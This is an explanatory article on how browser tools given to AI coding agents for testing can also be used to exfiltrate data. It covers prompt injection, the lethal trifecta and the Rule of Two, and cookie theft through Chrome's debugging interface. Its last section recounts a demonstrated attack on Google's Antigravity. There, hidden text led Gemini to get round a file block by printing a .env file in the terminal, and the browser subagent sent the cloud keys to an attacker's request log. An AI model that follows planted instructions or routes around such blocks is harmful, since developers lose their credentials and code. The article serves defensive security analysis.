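# Browser tools in AI agents: how the functions that test applications can also steal data

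## How agents use a browser to check software

Browser tools are functions that let an AI agent operate a web browser, for example by opening an address, reading a page, clicking a button or typing into a field. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, observing each result before choosing the next step. Coding agents write and run software, usually with access to a code repository and a terminal. Commercial examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Google's Antigravity, all of which can open a web application they have just built in a browser and check whether it works.

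The browser functions that agents use to test software are also enough to collect private data and send it to someone else. A browser that can open a local test page can usually open a webmail account too, and the tool that enters test details into a form can also enter a customer list into a form that an outsider controls. Security researchers use the term "exfiltration" for moving data to a party that has no authority to hold it.

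### The observe-and-act loop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make a login form reject malformed email addresses. The agent edits the form's code, starts the application on the developer's computer, and opens it in the browser at a local address such as localhost:3000. It types an incomplete email address and an invented password, then clicks the button. No error message appears, so the agent reads the browser's console, which logs errors from the page's scripts. It finds that the script refers to the message box by a name that the agent changed two edits earlier. The agent corrects the name, reloads the page, and repeats the test, and this time the message appears. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome* includes almost the same sample request, in which the user asks Claude to open the local address, submit the login form with invalid data, and check the error messages.

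*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's use of a browser as an observe-then-act loop. At each step, the model receives the state of the page and chooses its next action based on its context, which contains the user's instructions and everything the agent has observed and done so far. Text from web pages is therefore in the same context as the user's instructions, and the model has to tell the two apart.

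Some systems split the loop of changing and testing software between two agents. In an example from the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), a coding agent changes an application and launches it. A separate web test agent then edits the title of a record, saves it and reloads the page to see whether the new title is still there. If it is not, the coding agent receives a report with the discrepancy, the recorded actions and screenshots. The expected result stays the same for the next round, so the coding agent can pass the test only by repairing the application.

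### What the agent receives from a page

A language model needs some representation of the page, and there are two common ones. The first is an accessibility snapshot, a text outline built from the structure that browsers also expose to screen readers for blind users. For the login form it might look like this:

```
- heading "Sign in" [ref=e2]
- textbox "Email" [ref=e4]
- textbox "Password" [ref=e5]
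- button "Log in" [ref=e6]
```

To fill in the email field, the agent calls a typing function with the field's reference, e4, and the text to enter. Playwright, a widely used browser-automation library, offers functions like this to agents through an MCP server, a program that supplies tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. According to its documentation, snapshots require far less processing by the model than screenshots.

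A screenshot can show problems that the page's text outline leaves out, such as a button that appears in the outline but is covered by a banner that stops users from clicking it. Cursor's *Browser* documentation describes an agent that receives screenshots as images and can also read the console and the page's network traffic, so it can trace a blank panel to the failed request that caused it.

Agents can also run short scripts that measure a page directly. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) describes a diagnostic system that works this way. The system relays the raw measurements because of a problem with an earlier version, in which a second model interpreted the observations first. On a calculator project, that model invented a page title and some server errors, and the number of tasks passed on the first attempt fell from 11 to 4 out of 20.

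### Faults that the code does not reveal

An agent that only reads code and runs unit tests, which check small pieces of a program in isolation, will miss many of the faults in a web application. Yang and colleagues point out that wrong styling, missing page elements and buttons with no working script become visible only when a browser renders the page. The agent still needs the terminal to find out which software package is missing from a build, because the browser does not show this.

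Other faults depend on a sequence of actions. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 200 real bugs from 200 open-source web applications and asks agents to find and fix them, naming only the area of the product to look at. In one bug, from the project-board tool Focalboard, a board shared with a colleague never appears in the colleague's sidebar. Everything looks right to the board's owner, and the colleague can still open the board through a direct link. The failure shows only after nine steps across two accounts, and the fix is a single function call.

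The researchers inspected four agents' runs on this task, and all four agents reached the empty sidebar. Two treated it as a bug and fixed it. GPT-6 Astra moved on to other things. Claude Opus 5 judged the behaviour to be intended because the existing unit tests, which contained the same mistake as the program, checked that the sidebar did not change.

### What the check adds

Companies that sell coding agents speak highly of browser checks. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, said the "real unlock" of giving Devin a mouse and keyboard was its ability to test its own work. Nelle and Robbins, in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, wrote that agents "hit a ceiling" if they cannot use the software they create. According to Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), agents with their own virtual machines and browsers now produce more than 30% of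 the code changes that Cursor merges internally. That figure does not measure how much the browser contributed.

An engineer at Anthropic described two runs in which Claude Opus 4.5 built a video game maker from a one-sentence request. In the first, a single agent produced an editor that looked plausible, but the characters in the finished game did not respond to any key. The second run used three agents. One wrote a specification, one wrote the code, and one clicked through the running application with Playwright and filed bugs. This game was playable, but the run cost more than twenty times as much. The comparison cannot isolate the browser's contribution, because the second run also added an agent to write the specification. In early runs, the checking agent found real faults but approved the work anyway. With the later Opus 4.6, the engineer found the checking agent unnecessary for tasks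 the model already handled well, though it still discovered that a music program's record button switched on and off without recording anything.

Yao and colleagues tested how much using a browser helps agents fix bugs. Their standard prompt told agents to test the application in the browser like a real user, and both GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM 5.3 did so on all 200 tasks. When the researchers removed that instruction but left the browser installed, GPT-5.6 Luna opened it on 2 tasks and GLM 5.3 on 6. The share of bugs fixed fell from 42.0% to 39.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 43.5% to 31.5% for GLM 5.3. GPT-5.6 Luna's drop amounts to five tasks and could easily be chance, but GLM 5.3's is hard to explain that way.

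The WatchPoint results are similarly mixed. After a failed attempt, the system ran one script to inspect the live page and another to inspect files and server logs, then gave both sets of findings to the coding model for a retry. MiniMax M2.7 recovered 57.6% of its failed tasks this way (38 of 66), against 45.1% with test errors alone. The diagnostics did not help GLM-5, a stronger coding model, which passed 44.5% of all tasks within two attempts without them and 37.7% with them. Some of that drop may be noise, because each project stopped at the first task the agent failed twice, so one unlucky failure could remove many later tasks from the count.

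Agents that use the browser more do not always get better results. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) had 16 models build complete web applications and found a strong correlation (r = 0.72) between the number of browser calls and the share of working features. GPT-5.2 made 26.4 browser calls per application and scored 53.5%, while GPT-5.2-Codex made 9.4 and scored 37.9%. But the correlation may exist because better models test more. SWEeper-Bench, which used newer models and told all of them to test, found no relationship between the number of browser actions and success. Qwen 3.8 Max took 517 browser actions per task and fixed 28.0% of the bugs.

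The agents in that benchmark differed in whether they tried the right scenario and recognised a failure. When the researchers gave five of them a full description of each bug, all five fixed about 96% of the bugs. A browser helps agents find bugs, though how much it helps varies widely between models. The benefit is still large enough that removing the browser for security would make agents significantly worse at finding bugs.

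### Three arrangements

How much an agent could steal depends heavily on which browser it controls. A browser profile is the set of stored cookies, history, passwords and settings that one browser instance uses. Someone who keeps a work profile and a personal profile in Chrome has separate logins in each. A session is the logged-in state that lets a browser act as the user on a site. Cookies usually hold this state, so a person who signs in to webmail in the morning doesn't have to type the password again after lunch, and neither does an agent using the same browser.

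In the first arrangement, the agent gets a fresh test browser. The Claude desktop application has a built-in browser with a clean profile that contains none of the user's saved logins. By default, Claude checks its changes there after every edit. The Chrome DevTools MCP server, which connects coding agents to Chrome's debugging functions, also starts a separate instance of Chrome unless the developer configures it otherwise, according to Google's *Get started with Chrome DevTools for agents*.

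A browser that starts with no saved data may not stay that way. Cursor keeps cookies and stored data between sessions for each project, and Playwright's server preserves login state by default. OpenAI's *In-app browser* page for Codex ruled out signed-in pages, but a later OpenAI help page says users can sign in to websites in the built-in browser. Once a developer signs in to a real service there, the test browser holds a real session for that service.

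In the second arrangement, the agent connects to the developer's own browser. Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) explains that developers asked for this because some faults appear only after sign-in, and a separate browser would need its own login to reach them. Chrome shows a permission dialog each time the MCP server requests such a connection. Google also warns that an agent with a signed-in session can effectively act on the user's behalf. Anthropic's Chrome extension likewise gives Claude access to any site where the user is already signed in.

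OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* page recommends the in-app browser for local applications and the extension for sites such as Gmail or Salesforce. According to the page, Codex can switch between the two as a task requires, so a task that begins in the in-app browser may continue in the user's logged-in Chrome browser.

The third arrangement is agentic browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet. These are browsers for ordinary users with an agent built in or added as an extension. The agent works on other people's websites with the user's accounts, for instance by collecting laptop specifications from several shops and compiling them in a note-taking application. Agentic browsers are not used to test software, but much of the research on attacks concerns them, and it applies to coding agents wherever they have the same browser functions and logins. Coding agents also have access to the repository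 and the terminal.

### How a check can become a leak

Browsers keep websites apart with the same-origin policy, which stops scripts from one origin from reading another origin's data. An origin is the scheme, host and port of a web address, so `https://shop.example` and `https://mail.example` are different origins, as are `http://localhost:3000` and `http://localhost:8000`. A script on the shop's page therefore cannot read the user's inbox, even when both pages are open in the same browser.

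The policy has never prevented the user from copying a line from the inbox and pasting it into the shop's contact form. An agent operates the browser in the user's place, and Zverev and colleagues note that the policy does not govern this kind of data flow. Many legitimate tasks depend on such flows.

An attacker who can steer the agent therefore does not need to break the browser. In a prompt injection attack, the agent follows instructions in text that it should have read only as data. For example, a review of headphones might include a request to look up the reader's saved address and post it in a reply. A human shopper would ignore the request, but an agent might carry it out. Zverev and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which instructions hidden among Reddit comments led a browser agent to give away sensitive data from the user's logged-in sessions.

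The login-form check described earlier offers an attacker very little, since the page is local, the password is invented and a clean profile contains no accounts. Yao and colleagues blocked all outbound network access while their agents tested 200 applications, which shows that agents can test self-contained applications in strict isolation. Much development work, however, depends on outside services. In Vibe Code Bench, 28 of the 100 applications needed an email or payment service, for which Tran and colleagues supplied sandboxed versions, and the agents could also browse the web for documentation. Letting an agent test software without leaking data becomes hard when the work requires an outside page, a real account or both.

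## Why testing and theft need the same browser functions

Developers who want to prevent leaks can't easily remove the browser functions a thief would need and keep the ones that testing needs. In Playwright's MCP server, which offers agents more than 70 functions, 24 of them always on, the functions that testers use most are also the most useful for stealing data.

### The functions side by side

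For each function, the table lists common testing uses and what an attacker who controlled the agent could do with the same function. Playwright's documentation describes many of these testing uses.

| Function | Use in testing | Use to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| `browser_navigate` | Open the application at its local address | Open the user's webmail, or an outside address that has stolen text written into it |
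| `browser_snapshot` | Check that an error message appears | Read a private page |
| `browser_type`, `browser_fill_form` | Enter invented details in a form | Enter stolen text in a form that sends it to an outsider |
| `browser_click` | Press the button under test | Publish a post, or accept a request to share a document |
| `browser_file_upload` | Check that a profile picture uploads correctly | Upload a confidential file to an outside site |
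| `browser_network_requests`, `browser_network_request` | Find the failed request behind an empty panel | Read the login tokens that some requests carry |
| `browser_evaluate` | Run a script that measures a misplaced button | Run a script that gathers a page's data and sends it away |
| `browser_cookie_get`, `browser_cookie_delete` and related functions | Delete a cookie to see how the application handles an expired login | Copy the cookies that keep the user logged in |
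| `browser_storage_state` | Save a test login so that later tests can skip the login page | Save every login in the browser to one file |

The cookie and storage functions are off unless the developer enables them. Leaving them off does little to protect the data in an account, because the browser attaches the right cookies to every request. An agent that opens the user's webmail sees the inbox without handling a cookie. A thief needs the cookie only to use the account later from another computer. The `browser_evaluate` function is always on, and scripts run through it can also read a site's local storage and any cookie the site makes available to scripts.

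Another function that is always on, `browser_run_code_unsafe`, runs code in the Playwright server, not in the page. Playwright describes it as "RCE-equivalent", meaning equivalent to remote code execution, the ability to run any program on someone else's machine. The documentation advises developers to enable it only for MCP clients they trust. But a developer may have good reason to trust Claude Code or Cursor as a product without knowing what the agent has just read on a web page.

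By default, the server accepts only files from the project's folder for upload. Playwright's *Configuration* page describes this limit as a convenience and not a security boundary. The project's folder may also contain the most valuable files.

Every browser test has to open a page and read it, and these two functions are enough to steal data. The agent opens a private page, reads it, and then opens an address on the attacker's server that includes the private text, which the server records in its log. Some other functions are of little use to a thief, such as those that resize the window, check that a list is visible or replace a server's response with an invented one. A developer could keep these and drop many others, but the tests would still need to open and read pages.

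### What a call does not show

Functions with a narrow purpose are easier to control. A function that sends an email takes a recipient and a message, so a program can check the recipient against a list before the email is sent. Zverev and colleagues point out that defences built for such tools assume that each tool has a well-defined effect, and that browser tools break this assumption. A single click may open another page on the same site, send a request to a different site, or delete an account. The harness (the program that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls) cannot predict the result, because the page's scripts and the site's servers determine it.

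Suppose an agent tries to click the element e12. That element might be a link to the next product on a shop's product page, or the button that closes the account on a settings page. The call is identical in both cases, so a program that checks only the calls can't block one without blocking the other.

The effect of a browser function depends on the session as much as on the page. Clicking a button that closes an account does no harm if the agent created the account for the test, but the same click in the developer's own browser could close the company's account. The session also determines what the agent can read. The address `https://shop.example/orders` shows a login page in a browser with a fresh profile, but two years of purchases in a browser where the user has signed in.

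A program with information about the page and the session could make better decisions, but it would still have to guess what the site will do. According to Zverev and colleagues, this creates a dilemma because lenient rules let harmful actions through, while rules that treat every click as consequential repeatedly interrupt the user for approval.

### The confused deputy

Programs that act on someone else's behalf had this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics in a file there, so the operating system let it write to that directory. Users could also name a file of their own to receive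 the compiler's debugging output.

The company's billing file was also in SYSX. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing file, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had the user's permission to write the user's files and its own permission to write in SYSX, but it could not specify which permission it was using for a particular file. Checking file names would not have worked, because users had good reasons to name files in other directories and the list of sensitive files kept changing. Tymshare's rules for opening a file eventually grew to include fourteen "ands" and "ors".

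Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would write its statistics with its own capability and the debugging output with one that the user supplied. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

A browser agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It acts with the authority of the user's logged-in sessions but can take directions from anything it reads. When an agent clicks a button because a comment on the page told it to, the browser sends the same cookies as it would if the user had asked for the click, so the website receives a valid request in the user's name. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise tells companies that deploy agents that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions someone has authorised.

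The comparison with Hardy's compiler is limited because an agent can also mistake data for an instruction, whereas the compiler correctly treated the file name as a file name. Capabilities would limit the damage from such a mistake, because an agent testing a login form would have permission to use only the local application. They would help much less if the task required access to both a private page and an outside form, because an attacker could still get the agent to copy the wrong text from the page to the form.

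### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) is a widely used account of when an agent can leak data. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker who can get it to read their text can try to make it fetch private data and send it out.

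The combination often arises when a user connects several tools, but one tool can be enough. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server. An agent using it could read public issues, which anyone can write, read private repositories, and then create pull requests that exposed their contents.

A logged-in browser is also such a tool. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) divides an agentic browser's surroundings into four trust zones: the chat context, which contains the agent's history and working state; the outside servers that run the model; the websites, each with its own private data; and the wider internet. An ordinary browser keeps the websites apart, but an agent reads from all of them into one context and can write from there to any of them.

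For example, a developer might ask an agent to find out why long customer messages spill out of their box on the company's support page. The fault appears only with real messages, so the agent works in the developer's own browser, which is also signed in to the customer database. In one of the messages, a stranger has written instructions for the agent to look up other customers and include their details in a reply. The agent can open the database and send those details directly to the stranger through the support page's reply box.

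This browser gives the agent access to untrusted content, private data and a way to send that data out. The theft requires only navigation, snapshots, typing and clicking, all of which the agent might reasonably use to investigate the display fault. The model may recognise the message as an attack and ignore it, but if it does not, nothing in those four functions prevents the theft.

Web pages may soon give agents tools as well as text. Playwright supports an experimental interface, WebMCP, that lets a page register tools for the agent to call. The page's owner writes the tools' names and descriptions and controls their results, and Playwright tells developers to treat all three as untrusted input.

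Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned Willison's observation into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties at once:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

The limit applies until the agent restarts with an empty context. An agent that needs all three properties should not work autonomously and requires a person's approval or some other reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's external communication because it also covers changes of state that leak no data, such as deleting an account on a stranger's instructions.

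One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that fills in forms and visits arbitrary websites. It has properties A and C, so Meta removes B by running the browser in a sandbox with no saved sessions. Another is an internal coding agent that can change production systems. It has B and C, so Meta removes A by filtering what the agent reads according to who wrote it.

A typical coding agent can easily have all three, even with an empty browser profile. It reads documentation on the web, works in a private repository and can open outside addresses. The private data comes from the project's files, and the agent can send it out through the browser. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) discusses an attack on Antigravity that followed this pattern.

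Meta also allows an agent to change its combination of properties partway through a task. It might begin with web access and no private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. A coding agent, for example, could read all the documentation it needs before it receives the private code. The connection has to stay closed because any malicious text from the web is still in the agent's context. This is awkward for software work, because developers often return to the documentation after a test fails.

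Meta says the rule is not a complete defence. A user may approve a dangerous action without reading the warning, and an agent that satisfies the rule can still make mistakes or have more privileges than it needs.

### Similar functions, different access

Testing and theft use the same browser functions, but they usually need different access. The login-form check needed only a local address and an invented account, whereas theft requires a secret worth taking and a connection to someone outside. A developer can therefore prevent theft by either restricting the browser to the local application or letting the agent see only invented data, while leaving most of the functions in the table enabled.

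The best argument against treating browser testing as dangerous in itself is that the browser can be confined, as it is in GitHub's coding agent. GitHub gave the agent a browser, through Playwright's MCP server, so that it could reproduce bugs and validate its work (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent now has its own web browser*, 2025). The agent runs in a separate development environment, away from the developer's computer. By default, its browser can open only pages hosted inside that environment, according to GitHub's current documentation. A separate server for GitHub's own data starts with read-only access to the current repository. Within these limits, the agent uses its tools without asking for approval.

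Playwright has features that make such restrictions more practical. Its isolated mode starts each session with no saved logins. Its mocking functions, which developers must enable, let the browser return a prepared response instead of a real one, so an agent can check how a shop handles a declined card without contacting a payment company.

A server on a local address can still be vulnerable, however. Versions of Playwright's MCP server before 0.0.40 did not check which website a request came from. OSV's *CVE-2025-9611* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes how a malicious web page could exploit this through DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat a program on the user's own machine as part of the attacker's website. The page could then call the server's tools directly, without having to deceive a model.

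The argument from access is sound for an application that runs entirely on one machine, but many tests need more than that.

### Tests that need outside services or real accounts

Many applications rely on another company to sign users in. A user who clicks "Log in" goes to that company's page and returns with proof of identity. A browser that can open only local pages cannot complete this process. graham83 reported this problem in *Enabling Copilot Agent PlayWright MCP Server external access*, a thread on GitHub's discussion forum. The application used Microsoft's Azure B2C service for logins, and Copilot's browser blocked the redirect every time. Another participant complained that the agent couldn't write test code properly because of the restriction. One thread is not enough to establish how common the problem is, but business software routinely uses outside sign-in.

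If the browser blocks the sign-in company's address, a developer can permit that address, replace the sign-in step with a mock, or log in once and reuse the saved login. Playwright's *Storage & Authentication* page presents reuse as the main way to keep a login between sessions. The developer saves the browser's cookies and local storage to a file and loads them before later tests. Anyone who obtains that file can use the account until the login expires. This matters much more for a real account than for a test account with invented data.

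Playwright can also hide a password from the model. The agent types a placeholder, and the server enters the real password in the page. Playwright's documentation describes this feature, too, as a convenience and not a security boundary. An attacker who persuades the agent to type the placeholder into the wrong form receives the real password.

Payments raise a similar difficulty. Many shops load their card form from the payment company's servers. A developer can use a mock to test how the shop reacts to a declined card, but not to check whether the payment company still accepts the shop's requests. The application has to contact the company's test service to check that. This service moves no real money, and the developer can keep most of the protection by limiting the browser to a few named addresses.

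Email is harder to secure because its normal function is to send text to any address the sender chooses. A thief can use a test email service to send out stolen data if the service delivers real messages, but not if it only stores them.

Real accounts are the most serious exception. Chrome for Developers' *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* lists cases that call for the developer's own browser. Internal dashboards often require a company-wide login or a private network that a separate test browser cannot use. Asking the agent to sign in "often fails". A developer may also have spent several minutes reaching an error, perhaps late in a checkout process, and not want to repeat the steps.

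In the sample request on that page, a developer has a company dashboard open and wants to know why a label does not appear when the pointer rests on Friday's figure in a chart. The task needs only the dashboard page, but the connection gives the agent access to all the data in the browser profile, including open tabs, cookies and stored session data.

Here the developer can't remove the secret or the outside connection, because the fault may occur only with the real account. Copying the account's data into a test account might preserve the fault, but if the data is private, the agent can leak the copy too.

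Another browser tool for agents, agent-browser, can restrict the browser to a list of permitted domains. But this restriction can't be combined with attaching to a running browser, using an existing Chrome profile or loading a saved login, because pages from the earlier session might run before the tool could confirm that the restriction was working. A developer who needs a login of this kind therefore has to use another control, such as a limit on the network.

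### Chrome's debugging interface

Chrome's developers have dealt with the overlap between testing and theft since before coding agents existed. Other programs inspect and control Chrome and related browsers through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which both Playwright and Google's own Chrome DevTools MCP server use. *When your user is an AI agent*, a personal essay by a member of that server's team, notes that the protocol has no passwords or keys because its designers assumed that the connecting program was a trusted developer tool. If someone starts Chrome with a debugging port open, any program on the same machine can connect, read all cookies, attach to any tab and run scripts there.

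In 2018, a security researcher described how to misuse this access in *Stealing Chrome cookies without a password*. An attacker who could already run code on a victim's computer could start Chrome without a visible window, using the victim's data and with debugging turned on, and then request the cookies. Chrome stored the cookies encrypted but decrypted them to answer the request. The researcher reported this to Google, which replied that it was "working as intended" because the debugging protocol was meant to provide full access, including cookies.

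*Hands in the Cookie Jar* (2020), published by SpecterOps, a company that tests other organisations' defences, describes using the method on a Mac where the team had only an ordinary user's privileges. Stolen cookies let the team into services protected by multi-factor authentication because the victim had already completed the extra login step.

Google later made Chrome's stored cookies harder to steal on Windows. Chrome had protected them from other users of the computer but not from malicious programs that the victim had started. Google (2024) announced App-Bound Encryption in July, starting with cookies in Chrome 127. A privileged service now checks which application made the request before it decrypts the data, so an ordinary malicious program can no longer decrypt Chrome's cookies by itself.

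Thieves responded to Chrome's new App-Bound Encryption by requesting the encrypted data from Chrome itself. Elastic's *Katz and Mouse Game* examined five families of data-stealing malware and found remote debugging among the methods they used to get around the encryption. Google's *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security* (Harris, 2025) reported that the encryption had substantially reduced this kind of account theft, but that attackers had since made more use of remote debugging. Harris cited internal data without giving figures.

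In that announcement, dated 17 March 2025, Google said it was restricting the interface. From Chrome 136, the command-line switches that turn on remote debugging no longer work with the user's default data directory. Developers have to point Chrome to a separate directory, which has its own encryption key and initially contains none of the user's logins. For automated tests, Google recommended Chrome for Testing, a separate version of the browser where the switches still work as before.

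Google thus left the protocol's functions intact and removed the valuable data, as the argument from access recommends. This made theft harder but did not end it. *Dough No! Revisiting Cookie Theft* (Gomez, 2025) surveyed the methods still available in August 2025. Many required an attacker to gain system privileges, inject code into the browser or persuade the user to log in again. Microsoft's Edge, which shares much of Chrome's code, had not adopted the restriction.

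The new rule also kept coding agents out of developers' logged-in browsers. On 11 December 2025, nine months after the restriction, Google announced a feature that lets agents connect to a browser that is already running. Google said the feature was in Chrome 145, then a pre-release version, but Chrome's current documentation lists version 144 as the minimum.

The developer must enable remote debugging on a Chrome settings page and then approve each connection in the permission dialog. A banner across the top of the browser shows that automated software is in control. The approval ends when the tool disconnects or the browser restarts, according to *When your user is an AI agent*. Some users have asked the Chrome team to have the browser remember their choice, but the team replied that it knew of no simple way to do this without also giving other programs on the machine easy access to the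 user's data.

The dialog is a good defence against a malicious program that tries to connect without the user's knowledge, but it protects much less against prompt injection, because the user has deliberately approved the agent's connection. The user gives consent before the agent reads any pages, and that consent covers the whole profile. If a page later misleads the agent, Chrome does not show the dialog again.

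In August 2026, *Return of the Cookie Monster* (Gomez, 2026) showed how to switch on the debugging interface in a browser that was already running, which avoids the restriction on how Chrome starts. Gomez's tools could then list open tabs, search the browsing history, take screenshots, copy cookies and saved passwords, and visit websites as the user. Visiting sites this way also defeats device-bound cookies, which are useless on any other machine, because the attacker never has to move them.

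The demonstration requires an attacker who is already running code on the victim's computer, with enough access to inject code into the browser. A malicious web page can't do this, so the demonstration provides little evidence about how easily an attacker could mislead an agent. It shows how closely a thief's use of the interface can resemble an agent's. Gomez concluded that it is sometimes "easier to borrow the browser the same way your friendly AI agent would".

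The resemblance also causes trouble for security software. detection.fyi's *Potential Cookies Theft via Browser Debugging* reproduces a rule that alerts companies to possible cookie theft through the debugging interface. The rule lists one known source of false alarms, which is developers debugging browser extensions. For the newer technique, Gomez suggests watching for programs that inject code into the browser. That method detects theft by how the debugging began, since the commands that follow could just as well come from a test.

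## A demonstrated theft: Google Antigravity in November 2025

In a demonstration in November 2025, researchers at the security company PromptArmor used a browser function meant for testing to steal cloud credentials through Google's Antigravity. Google had released Antigravity, a code editor built around AI agents, about a week earlier. PromptArmor did not publish a success rate, so the demonstration shows that the safeguards could fail but not how often.

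Antigravity's main agent, which ran on Google's Gemini model, could read and edit the project's files and run terminal commands. Once a developer had set up the browser feature, the main agent could also start a browser subagent, a second agent that operated the browser as instructed.

### From a web page to the attacker's log

A developer wanted to add a payment feature from Oracle's business software to an application, and gave Gemini a link to an implementation guide found online. Developers often give coding agents links like this when working with unfamiliar software.

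Halfway down the guide was a paragraph in one-point type, too small for a reader to notice but legible to a model. It described a nonexistent tool that would supposedly help the user understand the project's code. According to Willison, the text also gave a technical reason why the tool needed the project's keys for Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing service. Gemini treated the description as true and began to gather what the tool supposedly needed, so the theft looked like part of its task. The only safeguard at this point was the model's ability to recognize the text as an attack.

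Gemini then searched the project. It could read the source code, but the keys were in `.env`, a file where developers commonly store passwords and other secrets. The developer had included this file in `.gitignore`, a list of files that the version-control program Git leaves out of the shared code. By default, Antigravity also blocked the agent from opening files on that list, so Gemini's attempt to read `.env` with its file-reading tools failed.

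Gemini instead got the contents by running a standard terminal command that prints a file. Its reasoning, captured by PromptArmor, was that the terminal tool "operates at the shell level" and might therefore succeed where the file tools had failed. The restriction applied to the file tools, while the terminal ran with the developer's own permissions. PromptArmor describes the workaround as Gemini's decision, so an attacker would not have needed to know about the restriction or explain how to avoid it.

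The agent then ran a short Python script in the terminal to convert the keys and some code samples into a form that a web address can contain. It added the result to an address at Webhook.site, a service that lets anyone create an address and see every request sent to it. A developer might use the service to check what an application sends out, but the log for this address belonged to the attacker.

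Finally, Gemini told the browser subagent to open the address. Antigravity limited the browser to an allowlist of sites, but the default list included Webhook.site. When the subagent opened the page, the keys and code appeared in the attacker's log, without any click, form or login.

According to *Allowlist / Denylist*, an earlier page of Google's documentation, the browser would have asked the user for permission if a site wasn't on the allowlist, with a button to allow the site permanently. Google also checked each site's name against a denylist of dangerous sites. Checking only the name can't distinguish a developer's log at Webhook.site from a thief's, because both are on the same site.

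### Who was supposed to notice

During setup, PromptArmor accepted the settings that Google recommended. These let the agent decide when to show the user a plan for review and when to ask before running a terminal command. According to Google's *Agent Modes / Settings*, the user could instead make the agent always ask for review of its plans and limit it to a list of approved terminal commands.

The recommended combination was called "Agent-assisted development". Mindgard, another security company, quotes a Google article that described it as "a good balance" because the agent could decide to ask the user for approval. That works when the agent identifies an action as risky. In the demonstration, the hidden text had already led the model to treat the action as part of the task, and the same model had to decide whether to ask for approval.

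Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* (2025), by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, reports that many models, including Gemini 3 and Claude, refuse to download a program from a stranger's server and run it. With a few tricks, Rehberger still got attacks to work on both Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 inside Antigravity. PromptArmor's attack gave the model less reason to refuse, since printing a file and encoding text are routine steps in software work.

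A user watching the agent could also have stopped it, but one of Antigravity's main features was the Agent Manager, a screen for running several agents at once and checking on them occasionally. PromptArmor argued that this would leave most agents working in the background at any given time. A stricter setting would have shown the user the terminal command.

Each safeguard had a gap that the attack passed through:

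| Safeguard | Why it did not stop the theft |
|---|---|
| Block on files listed in `.gitignore` | It covered the file tools but not the terminal |
| Review of plans and commands | The misled agent decided when to ask |
| Browser allowlist | It included a site where anyone can log requests |
| The user's supervision | The product encouraged users to leave agents unattended |

### What removing the browser would have achieved

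The agent used the terminal to open the protected file and prepare the data, and the browser to send it. Without the terminal, the attacker would probably not have obtained the keys, because the file tools had blocked access to `.env`. The attacker could still have received the code samples, which those tools could read. This particular attack would have failed at the last step without the browser.

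But an attacker could have chosen a different last step. Willison asked whether the theft would have worked with curl, a terminal program that sends web requests. PromptArmor's published account does not include that test, but PromptArmor said it had found three other ways to leak data from Antigravity without the browser tools.

Embrace The Red describes two leaks of this kind. In one, the agent read the `.env` file with its file tool and sent the contents out with `read_url_content`, a tool that fetches web pages without requiring the user's approval. In the other, the agent's reply included an image whose address contained the stolen data, and Antigravity sent the data out when it loaded the image. Neither leak used the browser subagent or the terminal. The file tool could open `.env` in these demonstrations, presumably because the projects did not list the file in `.gitignore`.

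These may be among the three leaks PromptArmor mentioned, so the two reports' counts can't be added together. They still show that removing the browser would have forced an attacker to rewrite the hidden text but would not have protected the keys.

Closing the browser route would have been worthwhile as part of a wider restriction. If the terminal, the page-fetching tool and the image display could not have contacted unknown sites, the browser would have been the remaining way to send data out. The browser would also have mattered more if the attacker had wanted data from an account the developer was signed in to. In PromptArmor's attack, the secret was a local file and the browser only sent it.

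A restriction on one tool is therefore reliable only if no other tool lets the agent do the same thing. Antigravity's file block would have needed to cover every program the agent could start, including terminal commands. Its allowlist would have needed to cover every tool that could make a web request and exclude sites where strangers can collect data.

Developers could also limit the damage a thief can do with stolen credentials, whichever tool sends them out. Willison recommended giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. This does not protect private source code, which the agent has to read to work on it.

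### Google's warning and PromptArmor's objection

Google did not dispute that such leaks were possible. Antigravity showed a warning about data exfiltration when users first opened it. According to Willison, Google's page for people who report security flaws also listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as known issues. Reports of known issues did not qualify for a reward. Google said it was working on fixes.

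PromptArmor objected that a warning was a poor substitute for fixing the problem. The warning relied on users to supervise the agent and keep sensitive data away from it, while the product encouraged them to run several agents unattended and let the agents decide when to consult them. PromptArmor found it "extremely implausible" that users would review every action. The company also skipped responsible disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately and allowing time for a repair before publishing, because Google had already said it knew about the risk.

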